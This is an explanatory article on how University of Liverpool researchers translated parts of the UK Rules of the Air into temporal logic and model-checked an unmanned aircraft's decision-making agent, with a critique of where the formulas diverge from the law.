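# Model checking an autonomous aircraft agent against the Rules of the Air

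## Why an aircraft without a pilot poses a new certification problem

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its ground station, communication links and other supporting equipment. Between 2011 and 2014, a small group of computer scientists and engineers at the University of Liverpool and the Virtual Engineering Centre, a research centre at Daresbury Laboratory in north-west England, asked how a manufacturer could show that the software controlling such an aircraft makes sound decisions. They translated parts of the UK Rules of the Air, the law on how pilots must fly, into formal logic and wrote a decision-making program for a simulated aircraft. They then used model checkers, tools that examine every possible run of a program, to find out whether the program followed the rules. The group presented the work as a proof of concept.

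### An aircraft certificate does not cover the pilot

Certification is the process by which a regulator accepts evidence that an aircraft type meets the requirements for its intended use. In Britain the regulator is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which around 2011 shared the task with the European Aviation Safety Agency. The requirements developed over more than a century of manned flight, and they assume that the manufacturer is responsible for the aircraft while the state licenses the person at the controls. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) points out that a manufacturer never has to certify a pilot, because it can assume that a suitably qualified crew will fly the aircraft.

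When a program replaces the pilot, nobody has certified the decisions it makes, such as when to taxi, whether to accept a route and what to do about an oncoming aircraft. The program holds no licence, and the airworthiness code contains no test of judgement because it was written for aircraft with a person to supply it. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) shows how this gap affects ordinary safety analysis. Early in a design, analysts list a system's functions and ask whether it could act when it should not, fail to act when it should, or act wrongly. This method works well enough for a fuel pump but is little help with decisions that a pilot used to make, since regulators do not certify those decisions in manned aircraft. The paper distinguishes an aircraft that is "safe to fly" from one that is "flown safely". Decision-making software falls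 under both headings, because it is a piece of equipment and also flies the aircraft.

A remote pilot on the ground only partly makes up for the lack of one on board. The remote pilot misses sights, sounds and sensations that would alert a person in the aircraft, as Cameron, Webster and colleagues noted in *Certification of a Civil UAS* (2011). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, held in 2011 that an unmanned aircraft system (UAS) near other civil aircraft must have a remote pilot. Webster, Cameron and colleagues accepted this in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014) and assumed that the pilot could override the software at any time. But the pilot's commands travel over a radio link, and when the link fails, the aircraft flies itself until the link returns.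 So the question of who vouches for the software arises even for aircraft that a person normally flies from the ground.

The standard of proof is high. Under European airworthiness rules, the more serious a failure's consequences, the less often it may occur. Patchett and colleagues give the usual thresholds: fewer than one failure in 1,000 flight hours if the effect is minor, one in 100,000 if it is major, one in 10 million if it is hazardous, and one in a billion if it is catastrophic. Cameron and colleagues class a failure of detect and avoid, the function of noticing other aircraft and steering clear of them, as catastrophic because it could end in a mid-air collision. They acknowledged that Kelly and colleagues had argued for "major" in a 2007 NASA report, because air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart in the most tightly controlled airspace. The permitted failure rates for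 the two classes differ by a factor of 10,000, so the choice greatly affects how much evidence is needed.

Test flights cannot supply that evidence, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years in the air. Engineers can instead simulate flights under randomly varied conditions, but Cameron and colleagues judged that this might take billions of scenarios and could still miss a critical one. A manufacturer also cannot simply promise to match the failure rate of human pilots. Safety analysts do include pilots in fault trees, the diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures, but human behaviour is hard to analyse and the resulting failure rates may be unreliable.

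While these questions remained unsettled, UK practice confined most UAS to segregated airspace, which other users may not enter, or to flights within the operator's sight and below 400 feet. The uncertainty also produced a stand-off, because manufacturers wanted fixed requirements before they paid for a design, while regulators wanted to examine a working aircraft before they wrote the requirements. The Liverpool group hoped that a virtual prototype, built only in software but complete enough to test, would give both sides something to examine.

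### The guidance of 2010 and the Rules of the Air

The CAA did have guidance, though not yet regulations. Its document on unmanned aircraft, CAP 722, reached a fourth edition on 6 April 2010, according to the edition history in the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 722* (2020). The leading principle of the 2010 text was that an unmanned aircraft flying in Britain had to be at least as safe, and operate to standards at least as high, as one with a pilot on board. Cameron and colleagues summarised what this required for routine flight among other traffic:

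- **Safety:** the UAS must be no less safe than a manned aircraft.
- **Equivalence:** it must be able to comply with the existing rules and regulations of aviation.
- **Transparency:** it must fit in with other airspace users and with air traffic control as they are, without special services.

The studies are based on the 2010 version of the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance. The authority has revised it repeatedly since then, and *CAP 722* (2024) is an amended ninth edition.

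The Liverpool work mainly addresses the equivalence test, which the group did not always word in the same way. In 2011 Cameron and colleagues described it as compliance with existing rules. In 2014 Webster and colleagues described it as being "equivalent to manned aircraft in its behaviour". This is a stricter requirement, because an aircraft could obey every written rule and still behave in ways that no competent pilot would, for instance by setting off towards a thunderstorm when no rule forbids it.

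The project's central idea was to use the Rules of the Air as a written stand-in for pilot competence. Webster and colleagues reasoned that the airframe and the autopilot already have a route to certification, which leaves the core decision-making software. A regulator will want to know that this software decides as a pilot should, but human behaviour in general is very difficult to analyse, so "decides like a pilot" is too imprecise to check. Pilots must, however, follow the Rules of the Air, which are written down. The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007, which the CAA printed in CAP 393, run to around 15,000 words plus pictures. A verifier can therefore translate rules into logic and check every choice the software makes against them.

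The argument is weakest in its step from competence to rule-following. The researchers conceded that conformity to the rules is only part of the evidence needed for certification. Many rules also depend on the pilot's unwritten judgement. A rule of the form "in situation A do B" is written on the assumption that the pilot will first consider whether B would be dangerous. Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship, and it includes knowing when to depart from a rule for safety.

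The goal itself is also stated inconsistently. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the longer 2011 technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, the goal is software that makes the decisions a human pilot *would* make, while in the conference paper of the same year it is software that makes the decisions a pilot *should* make. Only the second goal can be taken from a rulebook, because real pilots make mistakes and sometimes break rules. It is also more sensible, because software shouldn't reproduce a tired pilot's errors for the sake of equivalence.

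Software verification has one advantage over the way manufacturers test manned aircraft. Patchett and colleagues remarked that test pilots are highly trained and highly motivated, and their decisions may not represent those of the airline pilot flying on a given day. A model checker can examine the same program that will fly the aircraft. Showing that the program is the right one, and that its surroundings behave as the checker assumes, requires separate evidence.

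### Who did the work and who paid for it

Four people wrote most of the studies: Matt Webster and Neil Cameron, both postdoctoral researchers; Michael Fisher, a professor of computer science; and Mike Jump, a lecturer in engineering. They were based at the Virtual Engineering Centre (VEC), a University of Liverpool initiative whose partners included BAE Systems, Airbus UK, the engineering firm Morson Projects, the regional aerospace alliance and the public research council that ran Daresbury. The VEC existed to help the region's aerospace firms design and test products virtually. For one of its work packages, on testing and certification, Cameron and colleagues chose a case study of a simulated flight from Aberporth in west Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, mostly along controlled air corridors.

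BAE Systems was both a partner and an adviser. Webster and colleagues consulted the company's autonomous systems researchers at Warton in Lancashire before modelling fragments of a typical UAS control program, and they thanked two BAE employees, Charles Patchett and Ben Gorry, for guidance. The 2014 acknowledgements list Patchett as a member of the VEC, and in 2015 he was writing with Jump and Fisher from the University of Liverpool. The industrial advice therefore came from people close to the project, which helps with realism but isn't an independent review.

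The studies also mention ASTRAEA (Autonomous Systems Technology Related Airborne Evaluation and Assessment), a much larger British programme that aimed to make routine UAS flight possible in all classes of airspace. FlightGlobal's *Funding guaranteed for first three years of ASTRAEA research, development and demonstration* reported a first phase of £32 million over three years from January 2006, funded equally by government and industry bodies. The programme's twelve topics covered the problem the Liverpool group worked on. Its director, Dopping-Hepenstal, writes in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that they included good airmanship and "decision modelling", meaning an on-board system that would replicate the pilot's reasoning and that a regulator could certify.

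Funding for the second phase took longer to find. The Technology Strategy Board, the government's innovation agency, turned down the first bid, and the companies carried on at their own expense. FlightGlobal reported that the plan that finally went ahead was worth £30.5 million, with £16 million from industry, £4.5 million from the Board and up to £10 million from regional bodies. One of its two projects was on keeping aircraft apart. The other was on "Autonomy & Decision Making", according to Aerospace Manufacturing's *TSB to invest £4.5m into autonomous UAS technology*. The seven main companies were Airbus (earlier EADS), Agent Oriented Software, BAE Systems, Cobham, QinetiQ, Rolls-Royce and Thales. In April 2013 they flew an adapted Jetstream airliner 500 miles from Warton to Inverness. A pilot on the ground commanded the aircraft, and a safety pilot oversaw the flight.

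A smaller phase, 3a, began in January 2014 and ran for 18 months on £1.26 million, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute's *BAE Systems* page. It concentrated on "virtual certification". The companies had taken a fully certified aircraft, the Jetstream 31, converted it on paper into an unmanned one, amended its certification documents to match and sent them to the CAA for comment. FlightGlobal's *UK ASTRAEA programme denied further government funding* reported that the government then rejected a bid for phase 3b, which would have paid for more flight tests.

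The acknowledgements in Webster and colleagues' 2011 paper, Cameron and colleagues' 2011 paper and the 2014 journal article all credit the VEC, with money from the Northwest Regional Development Agency and the European Regional Development Fund. The University of Liverpool's *Autonomous Vehicles* page also names the VEC as the collaborator on unmanned aircraft. Webster and colleagues named ASTRAEA and ASTRAEA II, alongside an office of the US Federal Aviation Administration, as the projects charged with meeting the regulatory challenge, but not as sponsors, so the papers do not support the assumption that the Liverpool proofs were an ASTRAEA product.

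The partner lists are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Science|Business' *UK government to invest £16 million in new technologies for unmanned flights* lists eight universities in ASTRAEA's first phase, and Liverpool is not among them. The partners in phase 3a were all companies. But Dopping-Hepenstal put the number of companies and universities in the first phase at about 100, so Liverpool's absence from a list of eight proves little. The two efforts shared BAE Systems as a partner, and the north-west's development agency contributed to both, but none of these documents shows that ASTRAEA funded or directed the proofs.

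### An agent that decides and a control system that steers

The group divided the pilot's job between two pieces of software. A *rational agent* makes high-level decisions, such as when to taxi, what to ask air traffic control and which route to accept. A *flight control system* turns those decisions into movements of the throttle and the control surfaces. Both receive information about the outside world and exchange messages with each other. A captain and an autopilot divide the work in much the same way when the captain dials in a new heading.

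The flight control system and the agent call for different mathematics. The heading controller that Cameron and colleagues built compares the aircraft's heading with the one it needs to reach the next waypoint and banks the aircraft to correct the difference, within a limit meant to hold the turn to about three degrees per second. Its quantities vary smoothly, and control engineers have long had methods for analysing such loops. The agent chooses between discrete options, such as cruise or emergency avoidance, accept or reject. Model checking suits such choices, so the group applied it to the agent and left the flight control system to established methods.

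The agent in these studies is called the *Executive*. A separate component, the Planner, searches a map of navigation points for the shortest path, and the Executive approves or rejects the result. In the 2014 version, the Executive also communicates with subsystems for air traffic control, detect and avoid, fuel, navigation, weather and airspace notices, and vehicle health. It polls them one at a time, which prevents a flood of messages and leaves the model checker with fewer situations to examine.

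A head-on encounter in the 2011 simulation shows how the parts work together. The detect-and-avoid function measures the distance to another aircraft on a collision course and alerts the Executive when that distance falls below 20,000 feet. The Executive changes the flight phase from cruise to avoidance. The heading controller receives a new heading to the right and turns the aircraft. Once the other aircraft has passed, the Executive changes the phase back to cruise and the flight continues to its waypoint.

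What makes the agent "rational" is that its reasons are explicit. Fisher (2015), in *Verifiable Autonomy*, defined a rational agent as one that must have explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them. The Executive follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme, which organises a program around a few kinds of item:

- **Beliefs** record what the agent takes to be so, such as its altitude or its current flight phase.
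- **Goals**, also called desires, record what it is trying to bring about, such as a completed mission.
- **Intentions** are the particular actions to which it has committed itself in pursuit of its goals.
- **Plans** are prepared recipes that tell it what to do when something happens.

The later versions of the Executive consist largely of plans in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. Each plan has the form

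`event : guard <- deeds`

The event triggers the plan, the guard is a condition that must hold, and the deeds are what the agent then does. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) gives a plan for the encounter just described. The event is an alert that an intruder is approaching head-on, and the guard requires the agent to believe it is in some flight phase, X. The agent then deletes the alert, records the phase as "emergency avoid", stores X for later and sends the matching command to the flight control system. A companion plan restores X when the alert ends. An investigator who wants to know why the aircraft turned can look up which plan ran and which beliefs satisfied its guard.

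The authors stress that the mental vocabulary is a metaphor. A belief here is an entry in a store of data. They kept the word because people naturally explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, so programs in that style are easier to write and explain.

Designers must also decide how much detail a belief holds. A sensor may report an aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots. The agent could store those figures, round them, or keep only the conclusion that separation is safe. The last option makes checking far easier, but it moves the judgement of what counts as safe out of the agent and into the code that interprets the sensor, where a proof about the agent does not cover it.

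### Model checking and the logic of time

A model checker covers every possible run of a program, while a test covers only one. The version that works directly on a program executes it in a closed environment and checks a stated requirement, called a *property*, at each step. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, the tool follows every branch. If some run breaks the property, the tool reports it, and a programmer can trace the steps that led there. If no run does, the property holds for the program within that environment.

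Most of the branches in these studies come from questions about the outside world, such as whether the controller will grant clearance or whether there is another aircraft ahead. Each yes-or-no question can double the number of runs, so twenty independent questions can produce more than a million runs, and thirty can produce more than a billion. Specialists call this the *state space explosion*, and it is the main limit on the method. Webster and colleagues say that checking a real program takes minutes, hours or even days, while checking a simplified model of one takes seconds.

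Properties must be stated in a language where "always" and "later" have exact meanings. The group used *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the examples below, ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Meaning | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|
| □p, "always p" | p is true now and at every later moment | □¬tanksEmpty: the aircraft never runs out of fuel |
| ◇p, "eventually p" | p is true now or at some later moment | ◇landed: sooner or later the aircraft lands |
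| p U q, "p until q" | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true | holding U cleared: the aircraft holds short of the runway until it has clearance |

Two of these operators are easy to misread. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so ◇landed is true whether the aircraft lands after ten minutes or ten hours. "Until" requires the second condition to become true at some point. If the controller never gives clearance, "holding U cleared" is false, even though the aircraft keeps holding and has done nothing wrong.

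The position of an operator also affects a formula's meaning. If ⇒ stands for "implies", then □(finalApproach ⇒ wheelsDown) means that whenever the aircraft is on final approach, its wheels are down. Moving the box gives finalApproach ⇒ □wheelsDown, which means that if the aircraft is on final approach now, its wheels will stay down for ever. If a translator confuses the two, the model checker will still return a definite result, but for the wrong property.

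### "Is taxiing" and "believes it is taxiing"

Ordinary LTL cannot express what an agent believes. The group's agent model checker adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, and the most important here is the belief operator, B. The formula B(exec, taxiing) means that the Executive believes it is taxiing. With these operators, "the aircraft is taxiing", "the agent wants to taxi", "the agent intends to taxi" and "the agent believes it is taxiing" are separate statements, and any of them can be true without the others. In principle, operators can also be nested, as in a belief about what the air traffic controller believes.

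A model checker can directly read whether the agent believes it is taxiing, because that belief is an entry in the program's store of beliefs. In the 2012 version of the Executive, however, the entry does not come from observing the aircraft move. When the agent leaves the ramp, a single plan sends the taxi command to the autopilot and records the new flight phase in the same indivisible step. The belief at that moment therefore means something close to "has given the order to taxi", and the agent would hold it even if a chock were still jammed under a wheel.

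Suppose the radio subsystem mistakes another aircraft's clearance for this one's. The agent believes it has clearance and taxis, so the aircraft breaks the law. Yet the agent still satisfies the property that it never believes it is taxiing without also believing it has clearance. A proof about the agent's beliefs can't rule out this failure, because it doesn't show that those beliefs are true.

There is still a reasonable case for stating the properties this way, because pilots too can act only on what they believe to be true, and an examiner judging a pilot's decisions asks what the pilot knew at the time. Webster and colleagues likewise aimed for the Executive to obey the rules according to the information it has. This approach requires assumptions about everything else on board. For their main set of proofs in 2014, they assumed that the sensors were always accurate. They had already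 written in 2011 that the sensors, actuators and flight control systems would also need to be certified, both separately and together.

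## Translating the Rules of the Air into logic, and the rules that resisted

A model checker compares a program with a formula, but no tool in these studies could test whether the formula means the same as the law. In 2014 Webster and colleagues assumed that they had translated the rules accurately, but acknowledged that nobody should take this for granted. They included a short note under each formula arguing that it was an adequate version of the rule. They also suggested borrowing from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system has to do, and named one of its methods, KAOS, but did not apply it.

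Those notes are the main evidence for the translation, and anyone can compare them with the statute. Some formulas in the Liverpool translations are too weak, so a program can pass the check and still break the law, and others are too strict, so a lawful program can fail. The weak formulas are more dangerous because people may trust a program that breaks the law.

### Three rules chosen for clarity

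For their first study, in 2011, Webster and colleagues looked for unambiguous rules relevant to a simple flight by a powered aircraft, from taxiing to landing. They left out rules that mention particular heights or distances, because their model contained neither. They wanted the rules to cover detect-and-avoid and partial autonomy, where the software needs a person's permission before it acts. They also preferred rules that might conflict with each other, since these would test the program harder.

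They chose three rules: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome, and do not taxi without permission. They wrote two versions of each rule. One describes the state of a simple model and suits SPIN, a widely used model checker. The other describes the beliefs of the Executive and suits Agent JPF (AJPF), which is built on NASA's Java PathFinder and checks BDI agent programs. In the formulas, ∧ means "and".

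| Rule | Formula about the model's state | Formula about the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right when head-on | □(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right) | □(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right))) |
| Turn left near an aerodrome | □((changeHeading ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right)) | □((B(exec, changeHeading) ∧ B(exec, nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(exec, toldOtherwise)) ⇒ ¬B(exec, direction(right))) |
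| No taxiing without permission | □(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance) | □(B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven)) |

These rules were picked for their clarity, so the success in translating them is a poor guide to how many of the others would translate. The group claimed only that the method was feasible for "at least some" of them.

Even these rules lost detail in translation. The head-on rule in *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* (2007) applies when two aircraft approach head-on, "or approximately so", and "there is a danger of collision". The formula replaces all of this with objectIsApproaching. The sensor therefore has to determine whether the approach is close enough to head-on and the danger great enough before the agent receives any input about it.

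The name of a belief can also mislead. In the plan that Webster and colleagues published for this manoeuvre, the agent records a turn to the right before it adds the belief objectIsApproaching. The belief therefore means something closer to "avoidance has begun" than to "the sensor has reported an object". An agent that could acquire the belief only in this way could ignore every sensor report and still satisfy the formula, because the formula's left-hand condition would never hold.

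The aerodrome rule is harder to translate than it looks. Translating "make all turns to the left" as a ban on right turns is reasonable, but the group's exception for being "told otherwise" is too broad. They used the phrase to cover ground signals, an air traffic controller's instruction and the pattern of traffic around the aerodrome. Under the statute, ground signals and the air traffic control unit can lift the duty to turn left, whereas conforming to the traffic pattern is a separate duty in the same rule. If the other aircraft are circling to the right and no signal or controller has authorised it, the pilot's two duties conflict under the statute, but the formula gives priority to the traffic pattern.

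The same rule applies near any place that the commander "knows, or ought reasonably to know" to be an aerodrome. The belief version covers only what the agent knows. If the agent has an out-of-date map and doesn't believe it is near an aerodrome, it satisfies the formula whichever way it turns, although a human pilot with the same map might have broken the law.

The state version of the aerodrome formula also allows the aircraft to turn right to avoid an approaching object, an exception that the belief version omits. If the agent believed at once that an object was approaching, that it had to change heading and that it was near an aerodrome, with nobody telling it otherwise, one belief formula would require a right turn and another would forbid it. Both formulas passed, so the agent can never have held all those beliefs together in the runs the checker examined.

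In the technical report of the same year, Webster and colleagues printed the taxi rule with an extra negation: □(B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ ¬B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven)). Read literally, this allows the agent to taxi only when it does not believe it has clearance. The conference paper has the correct version, and a typing error is the most likely explanation, but an auditor would still need to see the formula the tool checked.

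### The seven requirements of 2014

The 2014 journal article took seven requirements from the Rules of the Air and added others from airmanship. The table shows the legal wording of the seven beside their formulas. It shortens B(exec, p) to B(p) and uses "avoid" for the emergency-avoid flight phase. "inFlight" means that the Executive does not believe it is waiting at the ramp, taxiing, taking off or landing, and ∨ means "or".

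| Requirement | Legal wording | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on approach | "each shall alter its course to the right" | □(B(intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(avoid)) |
| Duty to prevent collision | "take all possible measures" | the same formula |
| Proximity | not so close "as to create a danger of collision" | the same formula |
| Clearance | no taxiing "without the permission of" the aerodrome or its control unit | □(B(taxying) ⇒ B(taxiClearanceGiven)), with matching formulas for lining up and take-off |
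| 500 feet rule | not "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure" | □((B(alert500) ∧ inFlight) ⇒ ◇B(avoid)) |
| 1,000 feet rule | over a congested area, not below "1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle" within 600 metres | □((B(alert1000) ∧ inFlight) ⇒ ◇B(avoid)) |
| Weather at the destination | without radio contact, "shall not begin a flight" into a control zone in poor weather | □((B(waitingAtRamp) ∧ B(destination(D)) ∧ ¬B(location(D)) ∧ B(unableToCommunicate(D)) ∧ (B(groundVisibilityLow(D)) ∨ B(cloudCeilingLow(D))) ∧ controlZone(D)) ⇒ □B(waitingAtRamp)) |

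The three collision rules share one formula: whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoid phase. The formula omits the words "to the right". Webster and colleagues defended the omission by arguing that once the phase changes, the Planner calculates a route that steers right and around the intruder. That may be true of their Planner, but the model checker did not examine it, so an aircraft whose Planner always swerved left would also pass.

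The other weakness is that "eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula is true even if the Executive changes phase after the two aircraft have collided. The 2011 formula was stronger in both respects because it named the direction and required it in the same state as the approaching object. The later version reflects a change in the software, in which the Executive chooses a phase and other components work out the turn.

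The group argued that changing phase satisfies the duty to "take all possible measures" because their Executive could do nothing else to avoid a collision. A pilot might climb, slow down or call the controller, and the duty presumably covers such options. On the group's reading, the duty depends on what the aircraft can do, so a designer who removes an ability also removes the duty to use it. The proof is sound for this program, but the argument that connects it to the law would apply equally to a very limited aircraft and a capable one.

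The proximity rule forbids a pilot from flying so close to another aircraft that a danger arises, but the formula only describes a reaction to an intruder that the sensor has already reported. To cover prevention, Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensor detects every intruder and that the Planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. These assumptions leave little of the rule for the model checker to test.

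The shared formula is too strict in one respect. Webster and colleagues note that the Executive responds the same way to an intruder from any direction. Under the 2007 regulations, when two aircraft converge, the one that has the other on its right gives way, and the one with the right-of-way "shall maintain its course and speed". An unmanned aircraft with an intruder approaching from its left is therefore normally required to carry on, but the formula requires it to take avoiding action.

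The clearance formulas are the most faithful of the set. The quoted rule concerns taxiing, and the group extended it to lining up and taking off, which makes the check more demanding. One apparent gap is that none of the three formulas includes the Executive's separate flight phase for taxiing in at the destination, although the rule covers taxiing at either end of a flight. The group also assumed that the Planner would produce only routes for which the aircraft had clearance, so permission to taxi to one runway could not lead to a route towards another.

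The logical versions of the two height-and-distance rules don't represent the distances as numbers. The 500 in "alert500" is part of a name, and changing it would not change the logic. The original rules prohibit being in a certain place, while the translations require a response when a sensor warns of it. Webster and colleagues' note also narrows the 500 feet rule to other airspace users, while the statute lists people, vessels, vehicles and structures. They knew that the rule belongs to the section on low flying, but used its distance as a reasonable minimum for separation in the air because the collision rules contain no number.

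The 1,000 feet rule fits this pattern badly. An aircraft flying too low over a town needs to climb or leave the area, but the formula requires it to enter the emergency-avoid phase, which Webster and colleagues describe as a right turn around an intruder. A program could therefore satisfy the formula by making a level turn while still too low over the town.

Both formulas have another gap. The Executive checks its detect-and-avoid sensor only during cruise and emergency avoidance. It receives no alerts on the approach to an aerodrome, so the formulas hold there regardless of other air traffic.

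The weather formula is more cautious than the rule requires. It begins and ends with "always", so if the aircraft is at the ramp, cannot reach the destination by radio and believes the weather there is poor, it must stay at the ramp for ever, even after the cloud lifts and an engineer repairs the radio. A program that waited an hour and then departed lawfully would fail the check.

The statute also lifts the ban if the commander has obtained permission from air traffic control at the destination before take-off. Webster and colleagues quoted the words that point to this exception, "Subject to paragraph (4)", but left the exception out of the formula. They also left out forecasting. The law concerns the conditions expected when the aircraft arrives, but the belief groundVisibilityLow(D) does not specify a time.

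The group could have translated the rule more closely with the "release" operator, R, which its logic includes. The formula p R q means that q stays true up to and including the moment when p becomes true, and forever if p never does. If p is "the ban no longer applies" and q is "waiting at the ramp", the formula holds the aircraft for exactly as long as the law does. The error therefore comes from the choice of formula, not from LTL.

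The group calls this requirement the "check-weather-before-flight rule", but that name describes rule 7(1), which obliges the commander to examine the weather reports immediately before flying, where it is reasonably practicable to obtain them. The formula translates rule 7(3), which specifies when the aircraft must not leave. An agent that never looked at a forecast would satisfy the formula, because it would hold no beliefs about poor weather.

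### Why some rules resist translation

Webster and colleagues acknowledged that they had avoided some rules and could express others only in part. The obstacles have different causes, so solving one often doesn't help with another.

Vague language is the most common obstacle. Besides "danger of collision" and "all possible measures", the 2007 regulations require pilots to pass "well clear" of another aircraft and to land into the wind "unless good aviation practice demands otherwise". In 2011 Webster and colleagues wrote that the rules are neither precise nor unambiguous, and that capturing their exact meaning would make the formulas very large. They dealt with vague terms by assigning them to another component. The simulation's 20,000-foot alert, for instance, came from a placeholder sensor that used distance alone and did not work out whether the other aircraft was on a collision course.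 This approach made the program checkable but did not settle what legally counts as danger.

Timing causes a different problem. After landing, an aircraft must move clear of the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". LTL can state that the aircraft will move eventually, which is too weak, or at the next step of the program, which has no fixed length in seconds. In 2014, Webster and colleagues proposed either using the next-step operator to require that the agent never delays giving the order, or using a real-time model checker such as Uppaal or PRISM 4.0, which can check deadlines. In a real-time logic, ◇≤5 x means that x becomes true within five seconds. They did not report trying either remedy on this rule.

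A deadline would improve the collision formula, but it would solve only half the problem with the landing rule. The statute gives no number of seconds, and how soon the aircraft can leave after landing depends on its speed, the position of the next exit and the traffic on it. "Possible" is also hard to express in LTL. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, a survey of how people write requirements for such machines, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out that LTL cannot express that it is always possible to reach some state. LTL describes what happens along each run, while possibility depends on what could have happened along another. The related logic CTL can express it, because its operators distinguish "on every path" from "on at least one path".

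The early models did not include distances or heights. The group proposed an explicit environment model with positions and speeds, and tried it on the 500 feet rule for a single kind of encounter, which a later section describes. They did not extend it to the 1,000 feet rule or to the weather rule's limits of 10 kilometres' visibility and a 1,500-foot cloud ceiling. The 2007 regulations contain other quantities that would need the same treatment, such as the limit of 250 knots below flight level 100 (roughly 10,000 feet). Such rules are easy to write in logic, but it is difficult to build a model of the world that makes the numbers meaningful.

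Some rules depend on likelihood or on another person's mind. Webster and colleagues listed "likelihood", "knowledge", "expectation" and "the other pilot's intention" among the complex notions that the rules use implicitly. An example of likelihood appears in rule 7(1), under which the commander must judge whether conditions that require flight on instruments "prevail, or are likely to prevail". For probability, the group turned to PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely a property is to hold. They rewrote the three rules of 2011 in its notation, so that the head-on rule became

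`P>=1 [ G (objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right) ]`

where G means "always" and P>=1 requires the property to hold with probability one. They then asked how often the aircraft would react correctly if its sensor sometimes missed an object. This experiment measures how reliably an imperfect aircraft follows a rule whose own wording is certain. It does not translate a rule that contains the word "likely", so the remedy was tried, but on a different problem.

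The group made more direct progress with intentions. In 2011 they gave the agent beliefs about which way the pilot of an approaching aircraft intended to turn, and split the head-on formula into cases. When the pilot intended to go right, the formula became □(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ∧ B(exec, intention(right)) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right))). They wanted to let the agent depart from the rule when following it would be dangerous. The sensor supplied the intention directly, so the experiment shows that a formula can represent another pilot's plans, but other software would have to infer those plans from cues such as a dipping wing.

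Finally, the rulebook is long, and much of its 15,000-word text consists of exceptions. The speed limit takes one sentence, followed by seven exceptions for particular classes of airspace, flying displays, test conditions and written permissions from the CAA. A faithful formula needs a term for each. The group planned to work through larger and larger subsets of the rules. Sogokon and colleagues concluded that formalizing all the rules "would not be practically feasible", although they did not estimate the effort.

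### Sixty more rules, and a theorem prover

D. Liu's 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool, *Formalizing Rules of the Air for Formal Verification of Autonomous UAS*, expressed sixty rules in LTL, which suggests that length may be the smallest of these obstacles. Webster and colleagues took the thesis as a further sign that LTL-based model checking suits this kind of work. By their own description, however, Liu concentrated on writing the formulas rather than verifying an aircraft against them. The thesis therefore shows that one person can write sixty formulas during a master's degree, but not that the formulas are faithful to the rules. A formula can misstate its rule, as happens with the weather rule, whose formula keeps the aircraft on the ground for ever.

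Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, a NASA-funded team, put a great deal of effort into translating a few sentences of the US regulations, the ones that decide which of two aircraft gives way. *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules* expresses them in PVS, a theorem prover, which checks mathematical proofs step by step. It leaves out some provisions, such as those for aircraft in distress, and considers only the geometry of an encounter between two aircraft at about the same height.

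Their treatment of "head-on, or nearly so" shows how much two or three words of law can contain. Each aircraft has a position s and a velocity v. Assuming that both fly straight on, the time until they are closest is

`t = −(s₀ − s₁) · (v₀ − v₁) / ‖v₀ − v₁‖²`

and the distance between them at that moment, the horizontal miss distance, is

`HMD = ‖(s₀ − s₁) + t(v₀ − v₁)‖`

Two aircraft are head-on, or nearly so, if each is ahead of the other, the miss distance is less than a threshold δ, and their directions of flight differ by 180 degrees, give or take an angle θ.

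The miss distance excludes aircraft that are technically on crossing paths but have nothing to do with each other, such as Carreño and colleagues' example of one over the Mediterranean and another over Australia. They do not fix δ or θ, because suitable values depend on the type of operation. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other on parallel tracks 1,000 feet apart. If δ is 2,000 feet, they are head-on and both must turn right, but if δ is 500 feet, the rule does not apply. The two numbers make explicit a judgement that the law leaves vague, so a regulator can see and dispute it, whereas the Liverpool formulas leave that judgement to the sensor.

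Carreño and colleagues proved several theorems from these definitions. Two aircraft never both have the right-of-way, and they are never both overtaking each other. When only one of two aircraft has crossed the other's path, either each has the other on its right or each has the other on its left, so the convergence rule no longer determines which has the right-of-way. Such theorems test whether a translation has consequences that any sensible reading of the rule should have. The Liverpool papers contain no comparable test of their formulas.

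Such tests have limits. In 2012, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon published an earlier formalization of the same rules, also with proofs of safety properties. According to Carreño and colleagues, it treated two aircraft as head-on only if their paths were exactly aligned and opposite. In a nearly head-on encounter, it therefore gave one of them the right-of-way, although the regulation requires both to turn. Its definition of overtaking was equally narrow, so in some cases it gave priority to the overtaking aircraft. It also gave right-of-way to aircraft that were moving apart, a case the regulation does not cover.

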